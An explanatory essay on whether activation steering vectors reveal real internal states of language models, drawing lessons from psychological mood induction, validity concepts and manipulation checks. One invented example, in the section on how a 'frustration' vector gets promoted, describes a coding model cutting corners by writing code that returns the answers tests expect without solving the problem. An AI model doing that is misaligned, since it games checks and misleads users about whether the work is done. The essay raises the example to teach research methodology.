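# When steering vectors show a language model's real internal states and when they show an artifact: lessons from mood induction

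## What is a steering vector, and what is claimed when it is said to reveal an internal state?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining the model or rewriting its prompt. Researchers choose a direction in the model's internal numbers that they associate with a concept, such as refusal, politeness or sadness. They add this direction, called a steering vector, to the numbers as the model processes a text, and then look at what the model writes.

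Engineers use steering to control models, and researchers also use it as evidence about what happens inside them. If adding a "sadness" direction makes a model's text gloomier, they infer that the model has an internal state of sadness that shapes its writing. Psychologists draw a similar inference from mood induction, a laboratory procedure meant to put a person in a chosen mood, for example by showing them a film or having them recall an event. How far the inference holds for a language model depends on how researchers obtained the vector and which of several claims they are making.

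### How activations pass through a transformer

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In one 7-billion-parameter coding model studied in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), the list is 3,584 numbers long.

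A layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the update from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ in a form equivalent to this:

m = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = m + MLP(m)

Here h is the activation. The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on one token at a time. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total for the most recent token into probabilities for the next token.

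Steering works because of this additive design. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 16 enters the sum just as that layer's own output does. Later layers compute from it, and it stays in the sum unless one of them cancels it. This is also a reason for caution, because later layers will compute from a meaningless vector too, and a large enough one may well change the output.

### Making the vector and adding it

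The commonest recipe is a subtraction. A researcher collects two contrasting sets of texts, A and B, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean activation on A) − (mean activation on B)

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use this construction under its usual name, contrastive activation addition. In later runs the researcher replaces the activation h with

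h' = h + αv

where α, the steering strength, sets the size of the push. A negative α pushes the other way.

A well-known example is the refusal vector of Arditi and colleagues (2024). According to Barez and colleagues, it was derived from prompts that made the model refuse and matched prompts with which it should comply. Arditi and colleagues searched over layers and token positions for the vector that changed refusal most. This is sensible engineering, but because the search selects a vector for its effect on behaviour, that effect is expected and doesn't support any particular theory about what the vector is.

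A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activations hold only two numbers. Three texts by frustrated writers give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), with a mean of (4, 2). Three calm texts give (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a mean of (1, 1). The steering vector is then v = (3, 1). Suppose also that the later layers use only the first number, h₁, and give the word "useless" the probability 1/(1 + e^−(h₁ − 3)). A new text has the activation (1, 2):

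| Steering strength α | Edited activation | Probability of "useless" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−2, 1) | under 1% |
| 0 | (1, 2) | 12% |
| 1 | (4, 3) | 73% |
| 2 | (7, 4) | 98% |

The vector works, and its effect grows smoothly with α. But the subtraction removed only what the two sets of texts had in common on average, so if the frustrated writers also used shorter sentences or more slang, v contains those differences too. At α = 2 the activation's first number is 7, while none of the six original texts went above 5, so the strongest effect comes from an activation unlike any the model produced without steering.

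Researchers read such vectors as internal states because of the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Adding the direction pushes behaviour towards the concept, and projecting an activation onto the direction (multiplying the two lists number by number and summing) measures how strongly the concept is present. They consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, but cite a good deal of evidence that some concepts do not lie along a single line.

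If the hypothesis held perfectly, the same vector could be used both to steer the model and to measure its internal state. The toy model shows that a vector can work for steering but fail as a measure. Since the later layers ignore the second number, adding (3, −5) changes the output exactly as adding (3, 1) does. But (3, −5) gives the frustrated text (4, 3) a score of −3, which is lower than the average calm text's score of −2, while (3, 1) gives the same frustrated text a score of 15, against a calm average of 4. Because the two vectors have the same effect on the output, a researcher could not tell from steering alone which one better measures frustration.

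### Four claims

"This vector is the model's frustration" can mean at least four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. **Adding v changes behaviour.**
2. **It does so through the named concept and not through something else.** The output changes because of frustration, and not because of slang, general negativity or the disturbance itself.
3. **The edited state is one the model can be in naturally.** Some ordinary input, with no edit to the activations, would put the model in the same state.
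4. **The model uses that state to produce the behaviour in natural runs.** When nobody is steering, the state arises and the behaviour comes about through it.

Claim 4 implies the other three, since "that state" has to be the named one and has to occur. Accepting claim 1 doesn't require accepting the rest. Shih and colleagues rank edits to activations in a similar way, from those that directly change an answer, to those that influence later computation, to those that change a value that later steps use according to its meaning.

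Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalize the problem with the toy vectors into an argument against inferring claim 2 from claim 1. A small push αv changes a model's output by roughly αJv, where J is a table of how much each output number changes when each activation number changes. If Ju = 0 for some direction u, then v plus any multiple of u has the same effect as v, so behaviour alone cannot identify one vector as the concept. This algebra covers only small pushes, and because J changes from prompt to prompt, a direction that has no effect on one text may have an effect on another.

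Their experiments are weaker evidence. They made vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two models, and added random directions at right angles to each. Trait scores shifted by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. But these figures measure the difference between one steered text and another, which would also be small if neither vector had much effect. In one comparison, two "sentiment" vectors more than 120 degrees apart counted as equivalent, which is strange if both were moving sentiment in the intended direction.

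Bigelow and colleagues offer an argument in favour of claim 2. On their account a model assigns a probability, which they call a belief, to a concept such as a psychopathic persona. In log-odds form,

log odds of the concept = log prior odds + evidence from the prompt

Examples in the prompt add to the evidence term, and steering shifts the prior term in proportion to α. Steering and prompting would then both change the same internal quantity. In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered whether various statements were something it would say, for five personas, with different numbers of examples and steering strengths. The fitted formula predicted held-out answer probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so steering cannot have worked simply by making "Yes" more likely.

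That supports claim 2 by ruling out one rival explanation, but others remain. The formula takes the belief to be proportional to the probability of the persona-matching answer, so anything that adds a steady amount to the log odds of that answer would fit equally well, whether or not it is a belief in the persona.

The gap between claim 1 and claim 4 has a parallel in neuroscience. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing immediately, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect did not reliably show what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues conclude that steering, like silencing, can show that changing something matters (causal relevance) without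 showing what that thing does (causal role).

### How a "frustration" vector gets promoted

Suppose a team collects 200 passages with a frustrated narrator and 200 with a calm one. At a middle layer of a model that writes code, they subtract the mean activation for the calm passages from the mean for the frustrated ones, then add the resulting vector to the model's activations while it works on programming tasks. The model cuts corners on 12% of tasks without steering and 41% with it. For instance, it writes code that returns the answers the tests expect without solving the problem. These numbers are invented.

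The results section makes claim 1, which the data support: "Adding the frustration vector raised corner-cutting from 12% to 41%." The discussion moves to claim 2 with "Inducing frustration makes the model cut corners," although the vector might equally represent haste, carelessness or an informal style, and the only evidence for calling it frustration is the texts used to build it. A paragraph later, "When the model becomes frustrated, it cuts corners" makes claim 3 by treating frustration as a condition the model gets into by itself. The abstract, which most people will read instead of the paper, makes claim 4 by concluding that "frustration drives corner-cutting in coding models" and recommending that developers reduce it.

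The wording changes from the first sentence to the last, but the evidence stays the same. An author could make each small change in good faith, yet each brings in a rival explanation that the data do not rule out. For example, the model may cut corners in ordinary use because the tests are easy to fool, without anything like frustration. A study that could support the abstract would need a different design.

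### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists have names for the questions that the team skipped.

*Internal validity* is the degree to which the manipulation, rather than some other difference between the conditions, caused the change in behaviour. It bears on claim 1. Steering has an advantage here over most experiments on people, because a researcher can run the same model on the same prompts with and without the vector, leaving the edit as the only systematic difference.

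*Construct validity* is the degree to which the manipulation and the measurements capture what they are named after. A construct is the unobserved state that a manipulation is meant to change, which here is frustration. Construct validity is relevant to claim 2. It also applies to the outcome, so a measure of "cutting corners" has to capture more than whether the model writes shorter programs.

*External validity* is how far a finding holds beyond the subjects, materials and settings of the experiment. It matters for claims 3 and 4 because natural runs fall outside the experiment. It also affects how broadly claim 1 holds, since a vector that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

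Claim 4 requires more than external validity in the usual sense. A sleeping pill makes people sleep at home as well as in the laboratory, so the finding generalizes, but pills don't cause ordinary sleep. Similarly, a steering effect could appear on every prompt anyone tries without showing how the behaviour arises when nobody steers the model.

### What an intervention supports

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Doing covers whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. Evidence from one level does not by itself answer questions at the next.

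Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability research, apply the three levels to claims about the inside of language models. Their running example is refusal:

| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Do certain activations go with refusing? | Activations at this layer predict refusal | Whether this layer computes refusal |
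| Intervening | Does editing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal, and whether the effect extends to new attacks |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. What change in its activations would have made it refuse? | That edit would have produced a refusal in this one run | What would happen on other prompts |

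Steering belongs on the middle row. Joshi and colleagues treat it as a separate case and conclude that it identifies a "control handle", meaning that the output varies with α. This does not show that the model represents the concept, which would require v to match an internal variable through which the model computes its output. The vector may mix several concepts, in which case claim 2 fails. It may also work through shortcuts that have no part in the model's natural computation, which would undermine claim 4 and possibly claim 3. A plain steering experiment therefore supports only claim 1, and only for the conditions tested.

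A researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt, with the same random seed and one activation changed, to see what it would have written with that activation, but this does not show what it would have written *had it not been frustrated*. To answer that counterfactual question, the researcher must know which activation is the unfrustrated version of the one observed, with everything else about the text left intact, and this link between activations and concepts is what is in dispute. Joshi and colleagues hold that swapping activations between runs is not enough for a counterfactual without a model of how the underlying variables depend on one another. They consider it an open research question when such swaps in transformers produce true counterfactuals.

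Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers' wording goes further than their methods. In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, they assigned one level to each claim's method and another to its language. Steering counted as intervention, while verbs such as "encodes" and "represents" counted as the highest level. About 54% of the claims used language above the level their method supports. This figure should be read cautiously because language models did most of the coding, with moderate agreement (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and many researchers who write "encodes" may mean only "predicts". Setting aside the cases that rested on conventional phrasing alone lowered the share to 47%.

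Two smaller audits in *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a paper on causal claims in the same field, support the same conclusion. In the first, none of the ten papers had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would single out one causal explanation. In the second, two human coders found no such section in any of 30 papers, though their exact counts on other questions depended on the coding rules. The shift in wording in the "frustration" example is invented, but such loose wording is common.

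Experiments can still support the stronger claims. Joshi and colleagues say it would help to show that the vector keeps working on new kinds of text, that its effects are limited to the concept, and that edits to it combine with the model's other computations as a theory of that concept predicts. These tests are further interventions, chosen to rule out rival explanations.

Some researchers doubt that the stronger claims are worth trying to establish. Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025) the pragmatic view that a method is justified if it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks, whether or not it reveals the model's true variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere.

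Both sides have a point, and which claim someone needs to establish depends largely on how they plan to use the vector. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals needs only claim 1, provided they test the steered model on the inputs it will receive in use. A team that wants an early warning of corner-cutting needs to know that the "frustration" reading rises before the model cuts corners in natural runs. They have to observe those runs to find out, because steering experiments don't show it. A team that plans to stop corner-cutting by training the frustration out of the model needs to establish claim 4, because the training won't remove the natural behaviour if it has a different cause.

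## What does mood induction in people have in common with steering a model?

Psychologists who study how sadness affects thinking often create the mood themselves. They assign people at random to a procedure meant to make them sad or to a neutral one, then give everyone the same task. If they instead compared people who already happened to be sad with people who were not, the groups might also differ in health, sleep or recent luck, and any of these could explain a difference in how they think. Parrott and Hertel (1999), in *Research Methods in Cognition and Emotion*, treat the induced mood as the cause under study and any measurement of it as a manipulation check, which tests whether the procedure changed the intended state.

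A steering experiment has the same structure as a mood induction experiment, with a vector in place of the induction procedure. Psychologists have had more than fifty years to find out where this design goes wrong, and much, but not all, of what they learned applies to language models.

### The main procedures

Velten (1968) introduced the earliest of the modern procedures in *A laboratory task for induction of mood states*. Participants read a series of sentences about themselves, which become steadily more cheerful or more gloomy, and try to feel the mood each one suggests. *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* (Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues, 2019) quotes one of the gloomy sentences: "I have too many bad things in my life." A control group reads dull facts, such as "Utah is the Beehive State." Velten then took seven measurements, including reported mood, writing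 speed and decision time. Those who had read cheerful sentences reported better moods, wrote faster and spoke up more often during the tests than the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly on a measure of perceptual ambiguity.

Participants have less to do when a film is used to induce the mood. In *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness*, Mageras, McGinn and Quigley (2026) showed online participants a clip lasting two and a half to four minutes, such as the scene in *Dead Poets Society* where students stand on their desks to support a dismissed teacher. Before and after the clip, participants marked how happy, sad, anxious and calm they felt on lines from 0 to 100. They also had to describe the clip to show that they had watched it.

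Music can induce a mood by itself, but researchers often combine it with another method. In *How does this make you feel?*, Zhang, Yu and Barrett (2014) combined it with recalled events. Participants spent ten minutes writing about the angriest or funniest experience they could think of while music that matched the emotion played. They read the account aloud, listened to a recording of themselves reading it, and tried to relive the event. Then they rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt on nine-point scales. The neutral version used the same steps with an unemotional event and different music.

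With false feedback, the experimenter hides the purpose of the study. Lautenbach (2025), in *The effects of happiness and hope on executive functions*, told sports students that the experiment was about play and mental performance, and had them balance on an unstable platform. After each attempt, students in the happiness condition heard that they had done well or improved, regardless of how they had done. Those in the neutral condition heard only "Thank you. Next round." In the first of two experiments, Lautenbach excluded eight of the 37 students because they suspected the cover story. The method is still reliable on average. Nummenmaa and Niemi (2004), in *Inducing Affective States With Success-Failure Manipulations*, combined 32 studies with 2,468 participants and found that staged successes and failures can shift mood in either direction.

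### What the effect sizes measure

Studies of mood use different scales, so reviewers convert each result into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average:

effect size = (mean mood after the induction − mean mood in the comparison condition) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate their sadness from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If the control group averages 30 and the group that saw a sad film averages 50, the effect size is (50 − 30)/20 = 1.

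*Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures* (Westermann, Spies and colleagues, 1996) combined 250 effects from 11 procedures. A film or story worked best for both good and bad moods, especially when the experimenter told people to enter the mood. The largest synthesis, *The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020), covers 874 samples and 53,509 people. The average effect was 1.32 standard deviations, which would be about 26 points on the invented sadness scale. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, around 91% of people given the induction would score above the control group's average.

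Both reviews found larger effects for negative moods than for positive ones. *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in 45 studies that compared emotional clips with neutral material.

| Induction | Effect size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All procedures and emotions | 1.32 | Joseph and colleagues |
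| All procedures, negative moods | 1.59 | Same synthesis, as Mageras and colleagues report it |
| All procedures, positive moods | 0.91 | Same synthesis, as Mageras and colleagues report it |
| Films, unpleasant mood | 1.49 | Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues |
| Films, pleasant mood | 1.22 | Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues |
| Online video and music, sadness | 1.28 | Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues |
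| Online film clip, happiness | 0.43 | Mageras and colleagues |

The rows are only roughly comparable because some studies compare an induced group with a neutral group and others compare the same people before and after induction. The averages also don't show how many people's mood did not change. Clark (1983) estimated in *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory* that 30% to 50% of people do not respond to Velten's sentences, whereas almost everyone responds to music.

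For the comparison with steering, it matters more that these figures measure how much a procedure changed mood, usually by people's own ratings, and not how the mood then affected people. Lautenbach's happiness condition, for instance, raised reported happiness, and students in it also switched between two mental tasks more easily than in the neutral condition, by 0.43 standard deviations. Only the switching result is evidence about how happiness affects thinking. A procedure can change mood strongly while the mood has little effect on the task. Whether effects like this one replicate in other laboratories is a separate question.

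Westermann and colleagues found smaller effects on behaviour than on self-reports, and smaller effects when researchers controlled for cues about their expectations. The behavioural effects were still above zero, so they concluded that demand effects explain only part of the results.

### The inference that both kinds of experiment make

Psychologists cannot set a person's sadness to a chosen value. They show a film that should change it and infer the effects of sadness from later behaviour. Steering a model has the same problem. The researcher chooses exactly which numbers to add to the activation, but it is a hypothesis that those numbers represent sadness, just as it is a hypothesis that the film made people sad and did not just bore them.

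In the simplest case, where separate influences add up, the problem looks like this:

change in behaviour = change through the intended state + change through everything else

A single comparison between an induction and a control condition gives only the total. Velten's original design shows how the last term can enter that total. The cheerful and gloomy sentences are about the reader, while the neutral ones are about Utah. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues point out that thinking about oneself may make the mind wander more, so the sentences could change performance on a task even if mood had no effect on it. They therefore wrote neutral sentences that were also about the reader, such as "I buy groceries just like everyone else." For the "frustration" vector, the equivalent would be calm passages with as much slang and as many short sentences as the frustrated ones.

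One mood induction study tested whether Velten sentences contributed anything to the effect. In its main experiment, 445 people watched a video and then listened to music. During the music, some read Velten sentences, while others closed their eyes and followed an instruction to enter the mood. The positive and negative inductions worked, but the sentences produced no significantly larger change than the instruction did. Someone who had tested only the version with sentences might have credited them with the whole effect.

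A mood induction procedure can also overlap with the outcome being measured. Parrott and Hertel warn against using recalled events to induce a mood when studying how mood affects recall, because the practice in remembering could produce the result. A steering team would make the same mistake by building a frustration vector from stories about programmers who give up, then testing whether the vector makes a model give up on programming tasks.

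Psychologists have also treated an effective manipulation as evidence of a natural cause. Clark describes commentators who took the success of Velten's procedure as support for the cognitive theory of depression, which gives negative thoughts a causal role in the illness. They reasoned that if reading gloomy thoughts depresses people, then gloomy thoughts cause depression. Clark rejected this argument because the commentators assumed that participants change their mood by thinking the sentences, when they might instead change it by, for instance, remembering a funeral. In steering terms, the commentators had evidence for claim 1, that the manipulation works, and drew a conclusion close to claim 4, that ordinary cases come about in the same way.

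Some steering studies assume from the start that the model has the internal state they are steering. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along valence (how pleasant an emotion is), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). In their formal setup, they assume that the model maintains an internal emotional state made up of these three values. Their experiments measure how performance varies with the steering, which cannot test whether that assumption is true.

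### Ordinary input and direct intervention

Mood induction and steering differ most clearly on claim 3, that the edited state is one the subject can be in naturally. Films and music reach people through their eyes and ears, and Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation*, note that remembering the past is a common cause of emotion in daily life. People do enter the states these procedures produce, though the experimenter may have mislabeled the state, and it may be weaker or stronger than the everyday version. For Velten's procedure, Clark cites further evidence that the induced state resembles mild natural depression on a wide range of measures, including some that people would find hard to fake.

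Steering bypasses the input, so it is closer to brain stimulation than mood induction is. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to optogenetics, a technique that controls chosen neurons with light. Neuroscientists have long worried whether such interventions produce natural states. According to *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, adding or removing activity may force the brain into a state that would not otherwise occur. The paper also notes that artificial images and sounds in a laboratory raise a similar question, so unnaturalness is partly a matter of degree.

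Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce emotional behaviour without the emotion it normally expresses. *Revisiting Hemispheric Asymmetry in Mood Regulation* describes a patient who smiled and laughed without amusement when one nerve tract was stimulated during surgery, while stimulation elsewhere produced laughter together with positive emotion. In Parkinson's patients with implanted electrodes, *Affect before diagnosis* reports laughter with real mirth but crying without sadness. An observer who recorded only the laughing and crying would have missed the difference. These are a handful of clinical cases, but a steered model's gloomy text is ambiguous in the same way, because it may appear without the internal state it would normally express. Doctors could ask the patients what they felt, whereas asking a model raises problems of its own.

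Direct intervention can also bring out a network's own patterns of activity. *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* reports one such case. The paper's computer model suggests that this can happen because a network responds to a regular pulse with activity that it regulates itself, instead of just repeating the pulse. Later layers of a transformer might likewise turn an odd activation into a familiar one, but researchers would have to measure whether they do. A psychologist who induces a mood with a film can usually assume that the resulting brain activity is natural.

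For a language model, a prompt is the closer equivalent of a film. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted a procedure from research on people. They had a model write a short scene that would cause a certain emotion without naming it, then put the scene into the conversation as the model's own situation. The model then played 100 rounds of a card game in which two decks paid more per draw but lost money in the long run. Nobody edited the activations, so every state the model passed through was one that ordinary input can produce.

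When asked to rate the emotion, the models placed the scenes roughly correctly on scales of pleasantness and arousal. Yet on average the emotions did not significantly change how the models played, although anger made them less sensitive to penalties in some settings. The ratings may show only that a model can recognize an angry scene, so the small effect on play could mean that the induction was weak or that the emotion doesn't matter much for this game. Either way, using ordinary input solves the problem of naturalness but leaves us unsure which state was induced.

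### What steering makes easier

Steering has the advantage in most other respects. Zhang and colleagues had to put a neutral induction after every emotional one, partly so that anger from one procedure would not carry over into the next. A language model keeps no trace of a previous run, so researchers can test the same model in every condition without such resets. Sun and colleagues also held the prompt fixed and switched off random sampling in their main experiments, which makes a run repeatable. A researcher can then calculate the vector's effect on each prompt and see where it had none, whereas a psychologist comparing separate groups sees only an average difference.

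Giving one model a thousand prompts is more like giving one person a thousand tasks than like testing a thousand people, so even a precise result is weak evidence about other models.

Researchers can also record every activation before and after the edit, while psychologists mostly rely on ratings and a few physical measures. These recordings make a manipulation check easier because they show exactly what changed numerically, but researchers still need the check because the recordings don't show which of the changes is sadness.

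Controls are also much easier to make for a model. Researchers have to write neutral sentences and test them on people, whereas a program can generate thousands of equal-norm controls, vectors with the same length as the steering vector but different directions. Sun and colleagues' results show why these are useful. They report that performance does not simply rise or fall with the strength of an emotion, and they connect this with psychological theories, such as the idea that too much arousal harms performance. But a large enough push in almost any direction may damage a model's answers, which alone could produce a curve that peaks in the middle. If random vectors of equal length gave the same curve, the curve would not be evidence of arousal.

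Comparing effect sizes between the two fields would be meaningless, partly because steering researchers can set the strength of a push exactly, while psychologists have no such control over a film. In Sun and colleagues' method, a push along one dimension at the maximum setting, with an overall multiplier of 1, is as long as the activation it is added to. Psychologists can learn something from an effect of 1.32 standard deviations about what films and memories can do to people, but a steering researcher can often get a larger effect just by raising α. With sampling switched off, the standard deviation in a steering experiment would also come only from differences between prompts.

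Steering experiments, like mood induction studies, need to match controls on everything except the construct, check the construct separately from the outcome, and keep the induction material apart from the test. Parrott and Hertel also advise researchers to look for agreement across different inductions and tasks, since each has its own side effects. For a model, this could mean building sadness vectors from news reports, diaries and dialogue, and comparing them with a prompt that describes a sad situation. Agreement would be more convincing if the vectors came from texts with little in common besides sadness.

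### If a model has no moods

One could object that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove, that a language model has moods to induce, as a person does. A model may have nothing of the kind, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge the wide disagreement over whether AI has emotions like those of humans.

The comparison between mood induction and steering is about the inference, which takes the same form for any hidden variable. Suppose researchers find a direction in a coding model that they believe stores the value of a variable x. They edit it to change x from 3 to 5, and the model's answer changes. This could happen because the model now computes with 5, or because the edit changed the answer directly. The same two explanations apply when the variable is sadness. The edit would meet the highest standard in Shih and colleagues' ranking of edits only if the model used the new value in later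 steps: if the next line of the program is y = x + 1, the model should now treat y as 6.

The objection does affect how much evidence a steering study needs. When a sad film fails to change people's behaviour, psychologists can suspect the film or the task without doubting that sadness exists, because they have plenty of other evidence for it. When a sadness vector has no effect or an odd one, the model may have no such state. A steering study therefore needs evidence that the state exists as well as evidence of what it does.

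## How can an experimenter check that the intended state was induced?

The usual manipulation check for a frightening film is to ask viewers how frightened they feel. After adding a "fear" vector to a model's activations, steering researchers can similarly measure how strongly the activations represent fear. But if they measure with the same vector they added, the reading will rise whatever the vector represents.

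A useful check has to be able to fail. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much even a useful check shows when it passes.

### What a check can show

An induction can fail to produce the intended emotion, or it can produce an unintended one as well. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) give examples of both in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* Participants may find a film that was meant to be terrifying silly, and a heart-rending film may make them hostile towards the experimenter as well as sad. Asking about fear would reveal the first problem, but asking only about sadness would miss the second, so the experimenter has to ask about hostility too.

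Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, treat manipulation checks as central to good research. An experiment that uses a sad film to study how sadness affects memory assumes that the film made people sad, and a check tests that assumption. If the film didn't make them sad, no analysis of their memory scores can show how sadness affects memory. They argue that the debate about reforming psychology has dealt almost entirely with significance testing and has neglected design and theory, which they consider more important.

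*Secondary benefits of manipulation checks* notes that the results of a check can also help researchers improve their wording or choose where to recruit. It cites Ejelöv and Luke (2020) on the common worry about whether a treatment reached the people it was meant for.

*On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) argues that a check can neither confirm nor rule out an alternative explanation of an effect, and that outside pilot tests it therefore tells researchers almost nothing about construct validity. Suppose a film raises sadness ratings by 20 points and makes people give up on a puzzle 40 seconds sooner. The film may also have tired them, and they may have given up because they were tired. The sadness ratings would be 20 points higher whether sadness or tiredness made them give up.

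The two sides are mostly discussing different results. Fiedler and colleagues want the check because researchers can't attribute any effect to sadness if a good measure of sadness doesn't change. But a change in the measure rules out only the possibility that the film left sadness unchanged.

A passed check can also tempt researchers into a calculation it doesn't support. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* separates the effect of a manipulation from the effect of the state that it is meant to produce. To get from one to the other, a researcher might divide:

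effect per point of sadness = effect of the film on behaviour / effect of the film on sadness

In the example, this gives 40/20, or two seconds per point. This estimate is correct only if the film affected performance on the puzzle through sadness alone. The manipulation check provides the denominator but doesn't test that assumption, so *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* recommends measuring likely confounding variables along with the target state.

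Comparing sadder with less sad participants doesn't solve the problem either. The experimenter randomly assigned the films but not the sadness, so Hauser and colleagues class any link between participants' check scores and their later behaviour as correlational evidence.

### How often researchers check

Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 articles that five psychology journals published between January 2015 and February 2016. A third (204) included a manipulation check. In 180 of those, the check was a verbal question that always came at the same point in the procedure, so the researchers could not tell whether asking it had affected the results.

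*Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* (Chester and Lasko, 2021) reviews 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of one leading journal. Researchers had invented the vast majority for the study at hand, without validating them first. About 42% had no evidence of validity, according to VCU News's *An untested foundation*, so readers could judge them only by whether they looked suitable. Only 9% had both a pilot test or check and a citation for the validation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*. Most of the checks were single questions about how participants felt.

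These counts come from a few journals, and the second from just one. Still, they are reason enough for steering researchers to follow psychology's standards for validating a manipulation rather than its average practice.

### When asking changes the state

Hauser and colleagues mainly object that a check can itself change how participants respond. In one experiment they describe, sadness lowered people's ratings of their lives in general, but not if the experimenter had first asked how they felt. Describing the feeling apparently led people to attribute it to the induction instead of to their lives. In another set of experiments, an easy or difficult memory task influenced later judgments only when participants had rated how easy it was. A researcher who always included the rating would have wrongly attributed the effect to the task alone.

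Asking people to rate an emotion can also affect their physical response. Cardiovascular responses to an anger induction differed between people who rated their anger and people who did not. A page of questions about anger also reveals what the study is about, which can cause demand effects.

Asking participants about their anger at the end of the study keeps the question from affecting the outcome, but makes their answers less reliable. By then the anger may have passed, or participants may infer their feelings from what they did. For example, someone who has just punished another participant may conclude that she must have been angry. Hauser and colleagues therefore prefer to test the film beforehand on a separate group similar to the study's participants, and then leave the question out of the main study. Researchers can also use measures that participants don't notice, such as how often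 participants write "we" instead of "I". To find out whether a question affects the outcome, researchers can run the study with and without it.

Language models make it much easier to keep the check from influencing the main task. In *Don't Ask* (2026), Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models to rate states such as happiness from 0 to 9 at every turn of a conversation. They asked each question in a copy of the conversation and then discarded the copy, so no later turn contained the question or the answer. Researchers who use steering vectors can likewise run the check and the main task separately on the same model in the same condition.

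Copying keeps the question from affecting the task, but the question may still change what the check measures. Martorell and Bianchi tracked the models' states with probes, which are directions used for measuring instead of steering. Probe scores just after the rating question typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from scores just after the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted the scores just as much, so the shift did not depend on asking about feelings. To learn what state the model was in before the question, a researcher has to measure it before asking.

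### A check that cannot fail

The simplest internal check on a steering vector is to project the activation onto that vector before and after adding it. For a vector v of length one, the result follows from the definition of the edit:

(h + αv) · v = h · v + α(v · v) = h · v + α

The reading rises by exactly α at the point where the researcher adds the vector, regardless of what v means or which model is used.

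Suppose an activation is (2, 1), a "sadness" vector is (0.6, 0.8), and a researcher picks a second vector, (0.8, −0.6), at random. Both vectors have length one, and the steering strength is 5.

| Vector added and then used for measuring | Reading before | Edited activation | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sadness" (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Random (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | (6, −2) | 6 |

Both readings rise by 5. A team that tested only the first vector could report that its manipulation had strongly increased sadness, even though the random vector raises the reading just as much.

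Measuring with a different vector reduces the problem but may not remove it. If the second vector also has length one, its reading rises by α times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With α = 5, two sadness vectors with a cosine of 0.7 would give a guaranteed rise of 3.5.

A reading taken at a later layer still includes the added vector, because the residual stream carries it forward. But it can also include what the layers in between contributed, which the researcher can find by subtracting the part that came directly from the edit. Suppose a team adds 5 at layer 10 and the reading at layer 20 rises by 9. The layers in between contributed the other 4. If those layers add to the reading for the sadness vector but not for control vectors of equal norm, that is evidence that the model processes this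 direction differently from others, but not yet that it processes it as sadness.

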